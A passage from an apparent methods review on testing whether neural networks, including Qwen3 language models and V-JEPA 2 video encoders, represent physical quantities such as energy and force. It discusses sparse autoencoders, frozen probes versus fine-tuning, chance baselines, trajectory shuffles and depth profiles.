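Another option is to replace the coordinates with directions learned from the activations. In the August 2025 version of their study, Song and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, because a single coordinate often mixes several unrelated concepts. An autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a list of features c, then tries to reconstruct h from them:

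c = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

reconstruction = W_d c + b_d

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

average of |h − reconstruction|² + λ × average of (sum of the features)

The penalty keeps most features inactive. The researchers use twice as many features as coordinates, which gives 10,240 for Qwen3-14B. In the later version, they set λ to 0.001. They train a separate autoencoder for each combination of 11 blocks and five history lengths, 55 in all. They then correlate every feature with the physical quantity, as they do with single coordinates.

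Since an autoencoder learns its own directions, it could recover a signal spread over thousands of coordinates. In the earlier example, the direction that carries q has a variance of 26 and every other direction has a variance of 1, so a feature for q would greatly reduce the reconstruction error. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the activations. If they encode the energy only weakly, the autoencoder could leave it out with little effect on the error, although a linear probe might still find it.

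The format also suits continuous quantities poorly. A feature can't be negative, but the Lagrangian in the spring example oscillates between −1 and 1. One feature could hold L + 1, which is never negative and has an average activity of 1. Two features, one active when L is positive and the other when it is negative, would have a combined average of 0.64, so the pair incurs a smaller penalty. Each of them correlates with L at 0.92, although their difference equals L exactly. Splitting the range into more features would lower the individual correlations further.

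The network can also shrink the penalty without making the features sparser, unless the researchers limited the decoder's weights in some way they don't describe. Halving every feature and doubling the weights in W_d halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this makes the penalty almost disappear, so the features may be less sparse than the choice of λ suggests. Fixing the length of each column of W_d would prevent this.

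In the later version, Song and colleagues base their main results on raw activations. They report that the autoencoder features offer no notable advantage and give a similar curve across the blocks, which makes it less likely that the curve is peculiar to the raw coordinates. However, both analyses correlate one number at a time with the quantity, so neither measures how well a weighted sum of the whole vector could recover it. Ridge regression on the same recordings would measure this.

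### Should the model stay frozen?

All these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Another approach is to fine-tune the model (train it further on a new task) and see how it generalizes. The two approaches have led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of transformer.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted planetary orbits, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets to output the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that how a model extrapolates from a few examples reveals its assumptions, so a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should predict the correct forces. They call this test an inductive bias probe. The fine-tuned model failed this test, and a search for a formula that matched its predictions produced a nonsensical law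 of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that the model failed even though it was the size of GPT-2 and was trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the cause was unclear.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning caused the failure. In their view, the original transformer represents the force, but updating its weights damages that representation before anyone measures it. They recommend a ridge probe on frozen activations, with the same probe weights at every time step.

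#### The error bound

They support this with an upper limit on the error of the best linear probe. For a quantity s that changes by Δs in one time step:

average of (w · h − Δs)² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a term of order Δt⁴

Here ε is the model's forecasting error, Var(x) is the spread of the physical states, Δt is the time step, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. K is the curvature of the quantity, or how fast its gradient can change from one state to another.

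The derivation starts from a model that forecasts the next state by adding a displacement to the current one. If the model is accurate and its output is nearly a linear function of h, a weighted sum of the activations gives the true displacement, with an error of about ε. Multiplying the displacement by the gradient of s gives the approximate change in s. But the gradient varies between states, and a probe with fixed weights can only use its average, so the curvature term accounts for the resulting error. For linear momentum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so K is zero and an accurate forecaster must have a small probe error.

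For energy, the bound guarantees very little. In the spring example, T = v² and its gradient with respect to velocity is 2v, which averages to zero over a full swing. The probe in the derivation would therefore have zero weights and always predict no change in T. The bound still holds, but only because the curvature term is large enough to allow such a useless probe. For the total energy of a frictionless system, Δs is always zero, so predicting it requires no information about energy.

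The experiments also don't match the theory, because the bound concerns the change in the quantity, while the researchers train their probes to predict its value at the next step. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a poor forecast loosens it but doesn't imply that the probe must fail, contrary to what Internò and colleagues suggest.

#### The orbit experiment

To test their claim, they repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of 109 million parameters. They measured how well different methods predicted the force on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

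| Method | Average percentage error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| MLP probe on the frozen model | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 81.5% | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper blocks so much that their activations had little in common with those of the original model. In the coordinates that changed most, the highest correlations with speed and orbital radius fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues call this erasure, which seems too strong for a drop of that size. They also measured correlations with single coordinates, which can fall when information spreads to other coordinates.

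The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The linear probe learned from systems with many different star masses, but the fine-tuning data, which followed Vafa and colleagues, contained only one. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to this narrow range. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on narrow data can give a misleading negative result, which is a serious problem for the original test, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on varied data would do the same. Internò and colleagues also chose the block for the linear probe by comparing scores on the 50 test sets, so 0.91 is somewhat optimistic.

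Their evidence that the probe recovered Newton's law is weaker. They searched for formulas that matched the probe's output and highlighted one that contains 0.1/r², where r is the distance to the star, plus a sine term. They also listed 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus it was about 0.8, but the error was about 70%.

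A more basic objection is that force may be too easy to read from a model that forecasts positions. Acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

Multiplying the planet's acceleration by its mass gives the force. A transformer that predicted orbits only by fitting curves would need to hold something close to the planet's positions, and a linear probe could combine these into the force without any law of gravity. The high correlation is therefore compatible with Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. A frozen probe tests whether the activations contain the force, while an inductive bias probe tests whether the model readily generalizes according to Newton's law.

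#### When fine-tuning makes a model look better

Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error. Internò and colleagues tested several neural simulators, none of them transformers, on a supernova explosion, and all of them forecast it poorly. A linear probe for internal energy had an error of 140% on the best of the frozen models, but after full fine-tuning the error was 18%, with a correlation of 0.71. Since the original models forecast the explosion poorly, the fine-tuned one probably learned to calculate the energy during fine-tuning. Its score is therefore not a good measure of what the original model had learned.

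The successes with other fluids are less convincing. In a turbulent gas, a linear probe recovered the internal energy with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.32 for a regression on the raw input. But the energy in this system is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole gas, and pressure is one of the inputs. The regression failed because it had to learn a separate weight for every input at every point, about 65,000 in total, from nine simulations, while the probe on the model's activations used the same weights at every point. A regression on the raw input with shared weights could have recovered the current energy exactly, without the model.

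Liu, Sanborn and colleagues explain the original failure differently. As Internò and colleagues summarize it, standard transformers lack certain built-in assumptions but learn Newtonian physics almost perfectly once researchers add them. One is temporal locality, which restricts the model to the most recent states.

A fairer test would fine-tune one copy of the transformer on the data used to train the frozen probe, then compare the copy with the probe on new systems. It could also use orbital energy, ½v² − GM/r per kilogram of planet, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. No weighted sum of positions equals this quantity, so a linear probe couldn't compute it from the forecast positions alone.

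## Testing the result against chance and against the input

A correlation of 0.5 between an activation and the energy can be strong evidence or none, depending on the null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Searching through thousands of coordinates raises this baseline because some will match by chance. The input alone may also predict the energy well, before the model has computed anything.

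### How a search produces high correlations

Song and colleagues search 5,120 coordinates at each block and report the 30 highest correlations, so they select the strongest chance correlations along with any real ones. How high chance correlations can get depends mainly on how many independent values the data contain.

Each group in the study has 20 trajectories of 32 steps, or 640 recordings. The following figures are calculated for a study of that size, not taken from the study's results. They assume that the coordinates vary independently of one another and of the target.

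If the target is a new random number at every step, all 640 values are independent, and a typical chance correlation is about 1/√639, or 0.04. Among 5,120 coordinates, on average one has a correlation above 0.15 and 30 have correlations above 0.11.

The total energy E is constant along each trajectory, so it has only 20 distinct values. If an activation also varies only between trajectories, its correlation with E effectively depends on 20 pairs of numbers, and a typical correlation arising by chance is 1/√19, or about 0.23. On average, one coordinate would then have a correlation above 0.74, and 30 would have correlations above 0.59, by chance alone.

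Real activations also change from step to step. A constant can't follow these changes, so they dilute the correlation. If a share s of a coordinate's variance lies between trajectories, then:

correlation with E = √s × correlation between the trajectory averages and E

With s = 0.25, the top 30 correlations with E range from about 0.37 to 0.30. The formula also implies that no coordinate's correlation can exceed √s.

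The kinetic energy T, the potential energy V and the Lagrangian L change smoothly along a trajectory, so neighbouring steps have nearly the same values. If an activation and its target both drift, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the 640 recordings are equivalent to only about 80 independent ones. The problem is worse if both series oscillate at the same frequency but with unrelated timing, because each trajectory then contributes a single random number, the cosine of the phase difference. This could easily happen here, since the positions in the prompt also oscillate.

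| Activation and target | Highest chance correlation | 30th highest |
|---|---|---|
| Target redrawn at every step | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both drift slowly | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Both oscillate, with unrelated timing | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Both constant along each trajectory | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The coordinates of a real model aren't independent, because many carry the same signals. The search therefore covers fewer distinct signals, which usually lowers the highest correlation that arises by chance. But if a shared signal happens to correlate with the energy, many coordinates will too, so 30 high correlations may be no stronger evidence than one.

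Larger models also have more coordinates to search. With 1,024 coordinates instead of 5,120, the values in the last row of the table would be 0.68 and 0.49. Song and colleagues find that the highest correlation with L increases with the size of the Qwen3 model, and a small part of that increase could come simply from searching more coordinates.

### The random baseline in the KAIST study

Song and colleagues compare the correlations with the energy E to those with random values R drawn "at the same scale". They find substantial correlations with E at all the blocks they examine, but not with R, so they conclude that the correlations with E aren't due to chance.

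A Pearson correlation ignores scale, so it matters whether R changes along a trajectory. Song and colleagues don't say whether they redrew R at every step.

If they did, the baseline is too easy to beat. It would range from about 0.15 to 0.11 no matter how smooth the activations were. An unrelated quantity that stays constant along each trajectory would exceed it once roughly 4% of the activations' variance was between trajectories. The gap between E and R would then show only that E, unlike R, is constant along each trajectory.

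If R has one value for each trajectory, the comparison is fair, since R and E have the same opportunities to match by chance. But one set of 20 random numbers is a single draw from the null distribution, and an unrelated E would show stronger correlations than R about half the time. Many sets are needed to tell how unusual the correlations with E are.

The reported results suggest that R was redrawn at every step. Because of the √s ceiling, a coordinate that correlates with E at 0.6 must have at least 36% of its variance between trajectories. If many coordinates are like this, a random value fixed for each trajectory should also have sizeable correlations with some of them, but R has none. E also correlates substantially with coordinates in the early blocks, where the model has had few layers in which to compute an energy. This is a little suspicious, because stable differences between prompts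 would produce the same pattern.

### Evidence against pure luck

Other results in the study are harder to attribute to the search. The valid and failed groups have the same numbers of trajectories, steps and coordinates, yet T, V and L correlate more strongly with the activations in valid runs. If the activations were equally smooth in both groups, chance would produce equally strong correlations in both. The difference is smaller for E, so this argument mostly supports the results for T, V and L, which vary along a trajectory. These three quantities are also nearly interchangeable, so their agreement is closer to one result than to three independent ones.

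Song and colleagues acknowledge that most failed forecasts collapse to a nearly constant output, which limits the comparison. In these runs, the model takes its own flat series of x3 values as input, so its activations may oscillate less and correlate less with anything that oscillates. Failed forecasts with the right frequency but the wrong timing would make a better comparison, because their activations should oscillate about as much as those in valid runs. Song and colleagues leave this comparison for future work.

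The correlations also grow with the history length, as does forecast accuracy. Sample size can't explain the stronger correlations, because every history length yields the same number of recordings. They might instead arise because a prompt with a longer history changes proportionally less from one recording to the next. By the end of the run, the forecast makes up half of the text with 32 steps of history, but only 6% with 512. If this greater stability raises the share of variance between trajectories, chance correlations with E will rise too. Researchers need a separate baseline for each history length to rule this out.

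### Pairing activations with another trajectory's energy

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brain recordings with behaviour, since both tend to drift. In 1926, the statistician G. Udny Yule called correlations that arise this way "nonsense correlations" and gave the example of mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd comparison, finding that 70% of the neurons in a set of mouse recordings correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency (described in The Transmitter).

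Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested the possible remedies on simulated data. He generated 10 neurons with slowly drifting activity and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials, then predicted the variable from the neurons by linear regression. The standard significance test gave a false positive in all 1,000 simulations. When he tested on held-out time points from the same recording instead, the neurons still appeared to predict the variable in every simulation if he chose the points at random, and in 92% if he held out continuous stretches.

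Harris therefore defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment, not across time points within one repeat. His session permutation method tests for such a relationship. For the masses and springs, it would work as follows.

1. Choose a summary score in advance, such as the 30th highest absolute correlation at the best block.
2. Calculate the score with each trajectory's activations paired with its own energies.
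3. Shuffle the energies between trajectories, but keep each series of 32 values intact and in order. The activations from run 7 might now go with the energies from run 12.
4. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, including the choice of coordinates and block.
5. Do this many times and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing. The p-value is (that number + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

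If 40 of 1,000 shuffles match or beat the true score, the p-value is 41/1,001, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value with 20 shuffles is 1/21, so even that few can produce a value just below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out.

The shuffle doesn't rely on the assumptions behind the table of chance correlations. It preserves the smoothness of both series, the similarities between coordinates and the size of the search. It also accounts for patterns common to all runs. For example, if a coordinate tracks the step number and the kinetic energy tends to rise after the start, the two will correlate just as strongly after shuffling.

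Harris's most reliable method requires the experimenter to generate one of the series at random. With a physics simulator, researchers can easily simulate new trajectories that the model never saw and pair their energies with the recorded activations. But Song and colleagues grouped their trajectories by whether the forecast succeeded or failed, and either group may have unusual energies. New trajectories would need to be selected in the same way, so it is simpler to shuffle the pairings within each group.

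Researchers could also pick the 30 coordinates and their signs using 10 trajectories, then calculate the correlations on the other 10. These correlations would be noisy, but the search would no longer inflate them.

### Surrogate series that keep the smoothness

With only one long recording, there are no other trajectories to swap in. Researchers can instead create surrogate series, which are artificial data with the same smoothness as the original but no relationship to the target. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a neuroscience study, uses this recipe:

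x(t) = α × x(t−1) + random noise

A larger α makes the series smoother. The study sets α to about 0.8 to match real neurons, then counts how often each statistical method finds a relationship that isn't there.

This recipe produces drift but no regular oscillation, so it would make the test too easy to pass for springs. A recipe with two past values can oscillate. The forecasting rule for the mass on a spring, 1.732 × current position − previous position, already has this form, and adding some noise and a little damping turns it into such a recipe. But Harris warns that these models capture only series that behave like filtered noise. Researchers should check their surrogates on unrelated simulated data before relying on them.

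Another common method splits a series into its frequencies, shifts the phase of each by a random amount and adds them back together. This preserves the strength of every frequency, but it forces the end of the series to join its beginning, which real series rarely do. In Harris's simulations, the method produced far too many false positives.

He had more success with shifting one series in time and checking whether the unshifted pairing fits best. For unrelated data, the conservative version of this test gave false positives in less than 3% of simulations. But the test needs long recordings. A single 32-step run can be shifted by at most 15 steps in either direction, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. The test also can't be used for E, because shifting a constant changes nothing. Swapping whole trajectories is better for the KAIST data.

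### Untrained networks

A correlation can pass all these tests and still have nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to their emotions. The responses appeared because the researchers searched many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, with all its trained weights replaced by random ones. Some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

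A correction for multiple tests removes the weak correlations in that example. Scores well above chance are harder to interpret when a random network matches them, which could plausibly happen with energy. Suppose a network receives the position x of the mass on a spring, and a feed-forward step with random weights happens to produce max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their sum is the absolute value of x, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the potential energy V over a full swing, while x itself has a correlation of zero. A linear probe could therefore recover V almost perfectly from an untrained network.

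To run this control on Qwen3-14B, researchers would keep the architecture and replace the weights with random ones. They would feed the random network the same text the trained model processed. This text would include the x3 values the trained model generated, because a random network would generate gibberish instead. They would record activations at the same tokens and apply the same analysis, ideally for several random networks. Only the difference between the trained and random scores is evidence of learning.

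Replacing the weights of only one block tests whether that block contributes to the score. Researchers can also repeat the analysis on checkpoints from several points in training, if the developers have released them.

Probes can score poorly on trained networks too. Liao and Cao trained a network to predict the next state of a wave, described by 32 numbers, and a linear probe recovered the wave's energy with an R² of only 0.13. When they trained the network on the conserved quantity instead, the R² was 0.99. So, at least in this system, the architecture and input alone weren't enough to make the energy linearly decodable.

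### Control tasks

An untrained network changes the model and keeps the target. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), keep the model and change the target. Their original setting was a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels were arbitrary, the probe could only memorize them. They defined:

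selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have learned much of the task itself, rather than reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes at similar accuracy. They also found that probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, labelled parts of speech no more accurately than probes on a random representation, but were much more selective.

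The method doesn't transfer directly to energy. The obvious control, assigning a random energy to each trajectory, would give a score of about zero or worse on new trajectories however much the probe can compute, because no probe can predict random values it hasn't seen.

A closer equivalent rounds the current x1 and x2 to one decimal place and assigns a random number to each pair of rounded values. The same pairs recur in different trajectories, so a flexible probe can learn the assigned numbers and predict them on new trajectories. If an MLP probe does well on this task, it is probably also flexible enough to square the positions itself, so its energy score is weak evidence of what the transformer computed.

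*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the original control task hardly resembles a real language task, because its best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probe read activations from a random model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Activations that preserve the exact input make memorizing easier, which lowers selectivity even if they also represent the physical quantity well. Selectivity is most useful for comparing different probes on the same activations.

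### How well the input predicts the quantity

A relationship that passes a shuffle test may still come from something other than energy. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) recommend permutation tests for slow variables, but warn that it is harder to identify which variable a neuron represents. A transformer's activations contain much information about its input, so they may correlate with any quantity that is easy to predict from it. Researchers can measure this effect by predicting the quantity from the input alone.

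For the three-mass chain, the relevant inputs are the positions in the prompt and the differences between each mass's successive positions, which stand in for velocities. The kinetic energy T is a weighted sum of the three squared velocities, and the potential energy V depends on the squared gaps between neighbouring masses. Song and colleagues rescale each mass's positions separately, so the difference between two masses' numbers in the prompt isn't proportional to the true gap. But multiplying out the squares still gives V as a weighted sum of the three positions, their squares and the products of neighbouring positions, plus a constant.

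That makes 11 numbers in total. If the masses, springs and rescaling were the same in every run, a linear regression on these 11 numbers would recover T, V and E almost perfectly without a transformer. In the KAIST study, all three vary between runs, so the correct weights vary too and the regression would do worse. Researchers need to know how much worse before they interpret the score from the activations.

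The choice of input features matters a great deal. For the 2 kg mass on a spring, we can pool full swings at 1 and 4 joules and calculate the best possible R²:

| Numbers given to the regression | R² for T | R² for E |
|---|---|---|
| x and v | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| x² and v² | 1 | 1 |

A baseline with only positions and velocities would make any probe on the activations look impressive. The baseline also shouldn't have so many weights that it can't learn from the available data, which was the problem with the raw-input regression in Internò and colleagues' turbulence experiment.

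A coordinate that tracks only one mass can also look like a fairly good kinetic-energy coordinate. If the three masses contribute equally and independently to the variation in T, the squared velocity of the third mass alone correlates with T at 1/√3, or 0.58. Song and colleagues correlate the activations with x3, v3 and their squares, and find that x3 and its square behave differently from energy. For example, the correlations with x3 and its square are higher in failed runs. This makes it less likely that the energy result merely reflects the position of the third mass, but it doesn't show how much of T or V the inputs together can predict.

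### Removing what the input explains

When a simpler variable from the input predicts part of a quantity, researchers can fit the quantity to that variable on the training data, subtract the prediction, and train the probe to predict what remains. Rai and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* for a transformer that classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions.

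Rai and Ganguly trained a small Particle Transformer, with about 1.3 million parameters, to distinguish jets that come from top quarks from those that come from lighter quarks or gluons. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which can decay into two more quarks, so the jet may have three dense regions, or prongs. The training set contained 200,000 simulated jets, half of them from top quarks. For each jet, the input lists the energies, momenta and directions of up to 200 particles. Four blocks exchange information between the particles, and two more produce the classification.

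At each depth, a ridge probe takes as input the average of the particles' 128-coordinate vectors. It was fitted on 7,000 jets and tested on another 3,000. Two of the targets, D₂ and τ₃₂, describe the shape of the jet. D₂ combines the momenta and angles of pairs and triples of particles and is designed to detect two prongs. τ₃₂ compares how well three axes and two axes describe the jet.

The simpler variable is the jet's mass, which a probe could recover with an R² of 0.88 from the initial particle vectors, before any attention step. Mass alone explained 59% of the variance in D₂ and 26% of that in τ₃₂. Rai and Ganguly removed its contribution with a cubic polynomial.

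| Target | R² before the first attention step | Highest R² at any depth |
|---|---|---|
| D₂ | 0.741 | 0.903 |
| D₂ with mass removed | 0.368 | 0.807 |
| τ₃₂ | 0.342 | 0.660 |
| τ₃₂ with mass removed | 0.141 | 0.531 |

Most of D₂'s initial R² of 0.741 comes from mass, which explains 0.59 of the variance. The probe recovers 36.8% of the remaining 0.41, which accounts for the rest of the score. After adjusting for mass, the R² more than doubles across the transformer's blocks, from 0.368 to 0.807, while the high initial score makes the unadjusted gain look small. The initial vectors work as an input baseline here because the model hasn't yet combined information from different particles. The improvement over this baseline is better evidence of computation inside the transformer than the peak of 0.903.

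Rai and Ganguly asked whether the model represents D₂ better than τ₃₂ only because D₂ depends more on mass. After they adjusted for mass, the gap between the two variables' highest scores widened slightly, from 0.243 to 0.276, which is evidence against that explanation.

Besides mass, a probe could use the jet's class as a shortcut. The model is trained to separate top jets from the others, and the two classes typically differ in shape. A probe could therefore partly predict D₂ or τ₃₂ from the class, even if the activations held no further information about shape. Fitting and testing the probes on top jets alone would remove this shortcut.

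## Drawing the curve across depth, and what published curves show

Researchers compute the same score at many blocks and plot it against block number to find where in a model a quantity appears. This curve is called a depth profile, and claims that a transformer represents energy "in its middle layers" rest on it. Its shape depends on both the model and how the researchers drew the curve.

### Sampling and numbering the blocks

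Researchers who use correlations or ridge probes have little reason to skip blocks. In the energy study by Song and colleagues, storing 640 recordings at each of Qwen3-14B's 40 blocks would take about half a gigabyte, for 131 million numbers. Sparse autoencoders take more compute because they must be trained separately for each block. Covering all 40 blocks would have required 200 autoencoders instead of 55.

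Skipping blocks makes the curve less precise. If researchers probe every fourth block of a 40-block model and find the highest score at block 20, the true peak could lie anywhere between blocks 16 and 24, a fifth of the model. A reasonable compromise is to sample coarsely first, then probe the skipped blocks around the rise and the peak.

The curve should also include depth zero, the vector before the first block. In the KAIST study, the researchers record at the bar before x3. A bar token starts with the same vector in every prompt, so a probe at depth zero can't read anything about the motion from it, whatever the model does with energy. Attention has to bring in any information about the motion that it holds later. A video patch starts with its own pixels, so a curve for a video model can start higher.

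To compare models of different sizes, researchers express depth as a fraction:

depth = number of blocks completed / total number of blocks

A depth of one third is block 8 in a 24-block model and about block 13 in a 40-block model. Software often numbers the first block 0, so the output of "layer 5" in a 12-block model comes after six blocks, at a depth of 0.5. In a model this small, an off-by-one error shifts the curve by 8% of the model's depth.

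### Error bars from resampled trajectories

Steps within a trajectory are too similar to count as separate data, so the error bars should come from resampling whole trajectories. For one of the KAIST study's groups, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 20 trajectories at random from the 20, with replacement, and keep all 32 steps of each one together.
2. Recompute the score at every block from this one set.
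3. Write down the scores, the block with the highest score, and its lead over each of the other blocks.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Using the same set at every block makes blocks much easier to compare. Suppose two blocks score 0.70 and 0.66, each with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.04 would have a standard error of 0.042, too large to tell the blocks apart. But an unusual trajectory tends to affect both blocks in the same way. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the gap is only 0.013. Separate error bars at each block don't show this correlation, so they can make a real difference look like noise.

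Twenty draws with replacement contain only about 13 different trajectories on average. Having fewer distinct trajectories strengthens chance correlations, so the resampled scores are too high. Choosing the coordinates on one half of the trajectories and resampling the other half avoids this. With a fitted probe, all copies of a trajectory need to go into the same fold, or the probe will be trained on some of its test data.

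The highest point of a noisy curve is also higher than the true accuracy on average. If 12 blocks all have a true accuracy of 65% and each measurement has an independent error of 2 points, the best block will score about 68%, and its position will be random. This problem shows up in the resampled peak positions, which scatter across the whole model instead of clustering.

The null baseline can also vary with depth, because activations may change more smoothly from step to step in some blocks than in others. Researchers should therefore repeat the trajectory shuffle at every block and plot the results as a second curve.

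### Separating onset from peak

Probe curves for two quantities can peak at the same block but rise very differently before it. Suppose a probe for speed has an R² of 0.6 after the first block and climbs slowly to 0.8 halfway through the model, while a probe for direction stays near 0.1 for the first third and then jumps to 0.8. If the peaks match in depth and height, only the onset distinguishes the two curves.

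The onset can be defined as the first block at which the score gets halfway from the null baseline to the peak. In the example the baseline is 0, so the threshold is 0.4. Speed passes it at the first block, and direction passes it a third of the way through the network. Measuring from the lowest point of the curve instead would raise the threshold for speed to 0.7 and make its early signal appear to start later.

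The curve often plateaus near its maximum, and naming a single best block is then misleading. It is better to report every block whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the highest.

### Energy in Qwen3

In the August 2025 version of their study, Song and colleagues sampled 17 blocks of a 64-block Qwen3 model. For each block, they plotted the highest correlation between any sparse-autoencoder feature and the total energy E. For both the mass-spring chain and the coupled pendulums, the correlations were weak in the lowest blocks, rose sharply towards the middle, and then levelled off or fell slightly. They stayed above the random baseline throughout.

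This method could itself change the shape of the curve. Activations usually grow with depth, and a tenfold increase multiplies the squared reconstruction error by 100 but the sparsity penalty by only 10. If the researchers used the same penalty weight at every block, the features would be less sparse in later blocks, which could change their correlations with energy even if the model's information about energy stayed the same.

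The revised version makes that explanation less likely, because its main curves use raw activations. The researchers sampled 11 of Qwen3-14B's 40 blocks (0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36, then 39), used only springs, and plotted the 30 highest correlations at each block. The kinetic energy T, the potential energy V and the Lagrangian L again correlate weakly with the early blocks, most strongly with the middle ones and less with the late ones. L has the highest correlations of the tested quantities. The curve for E rises less, since E already correlates substantially with early blocks.

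The curve for the position x3 is roughly flat, which is useful as an internal control. If activations in the middle blocks correlated better with everything, perhaps because the model concentrates its signals on fewer coordinates there, the curve for x3 should rise too. The control isn't perfect, because in a simple spring the energies T and V oscillate twice as fast as the position. A shuffled baseline made from other trajectories' T and V would match the energies better.

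#### History length

Both versions report that correlations grow gradually as the prompt includes more history. The middle blocks already stand out with short histories, and longer histories mostly raise the curve.

The pendulums were an exception in the August 2025 version, where correlations with their kinetic energy fell at first and rose only at very long histories. Song and colleagues attribute this to potential energy, which makes up most of the total and, in their view, makes kinetic energy hard to capture from a short prompt. But a Pearson correlation does not depend on the size of a quantity, and if the pendulums conserve energy, the different trend for kinetic energy must come from differences between runs.

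In the same version, the random baseline for the springs fell steadily with history length. Chance correlations shrink when there are more independent values, so the longer histories may have supplied more data. If so, the raw heights of the curves can't be compared across history lengths, and the gap above the baseline would be a better measure.

#### Number of masses

The revised version's supplement compares chains of two, three and four masses, using L as the target. Forecasts get worse as the number of masses increases, but the correlation curves don't follow the same order. All three curves rise towards intermediate depths and then fall, with much lower correlations for the four-mass chain than for the other two.

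Failed forecasts also have lower correlations than valid ones, so Song and colleagues suggest that a weaker correlation with L may go with a larger forecasting error. They don't claim to have established this, and three chain lengths are too few to do so. The comparison does show that the rise and fall isn't limited to one chain.

#### Model size and model family

In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation with L always peaks at an intermediate depth. The peak stays at about the same relative depth and gets higher as model size increases. A shift in the peak's position therefore doesn't by itself explain why larger models have higher correlations at a given depth.

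Song and colleagues ran the same analysis on Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Ministral 3 and found curves that differ from Qwen3's in location, height and overall shape. They describe the three families' profiles as "qualitatively distinct". The middle peak is therefore so far a finding only about Qwen3. The Qwen3 models resemble one another in design and training, so agreement among their sizes doesn't show that the peak is common to other families.

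All three families give each digit its own token, so differences in how they split numbers can't explain the difference between them. Song and colleagues mention the models' different distillation methods (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), but the families differ in too many other ways to isolate a cause. The readout could also be responsible. Ridge probes on the same recordings would show whether the families differ in where they hold information about L or only in how they spread it over the coordinates.

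### A jump one third of the way through V-JEPA 2

The clearest published onset comes from video models. Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2, a family of Meta encoders trained to predict the internal representation of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which is trained to reconstruct the hidden pixels. They trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. In the impossible versions, an object may vanish, a cube may turn into a cone, or a moving object may suddenly reverse its path. The possible and impossible versions match until the frame where the impossible event occurs, so colour and texture do little to distinguish them.

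In the Large, Huge and Giant versions of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stays near chance (50%) in the early layers, then jumps to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. It peaks in the middle third and declines towards the output. The jump appears for all three kinds of violation, with both linear probes and attentive probes, which can weight individual patches. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

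Their method for drawing the curve has some good features. They probed every layer, used five-fold grouped cross-validation, which keeps related videos in the same fold, and reported the spread across folds. At each layer they chose the best of 20 training settings by validation performance, which can raise the scores slightly, but not by 35 points.

The largest VideoMAE-v2 model has a similar transition. The smaller ones don't show it reliably, and the researchers suggest model capacity, the amount of training data or the training objective as possible reasons. A jump at one third of the depth is therefore not a general property of video transformers.

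#### Speed, acceleration and direction

Accuracy at telling possible events from impossible ones doesn't identify a physical quantity, so Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball rolling across a frictionless plane. One set of 392 clips combines eight directions, seven constant speeds and seven starting positions. Another set of 280 clips uses five accelerations. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts 0.67 seconds.

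Probes can read speed from the earliest layers, but can read direction reliably only from the jump onwards. The horizontal and vertical components of velocity also become easier to read at the jump, which makes sense because each component is the speed times the sine or cosine of the direction.

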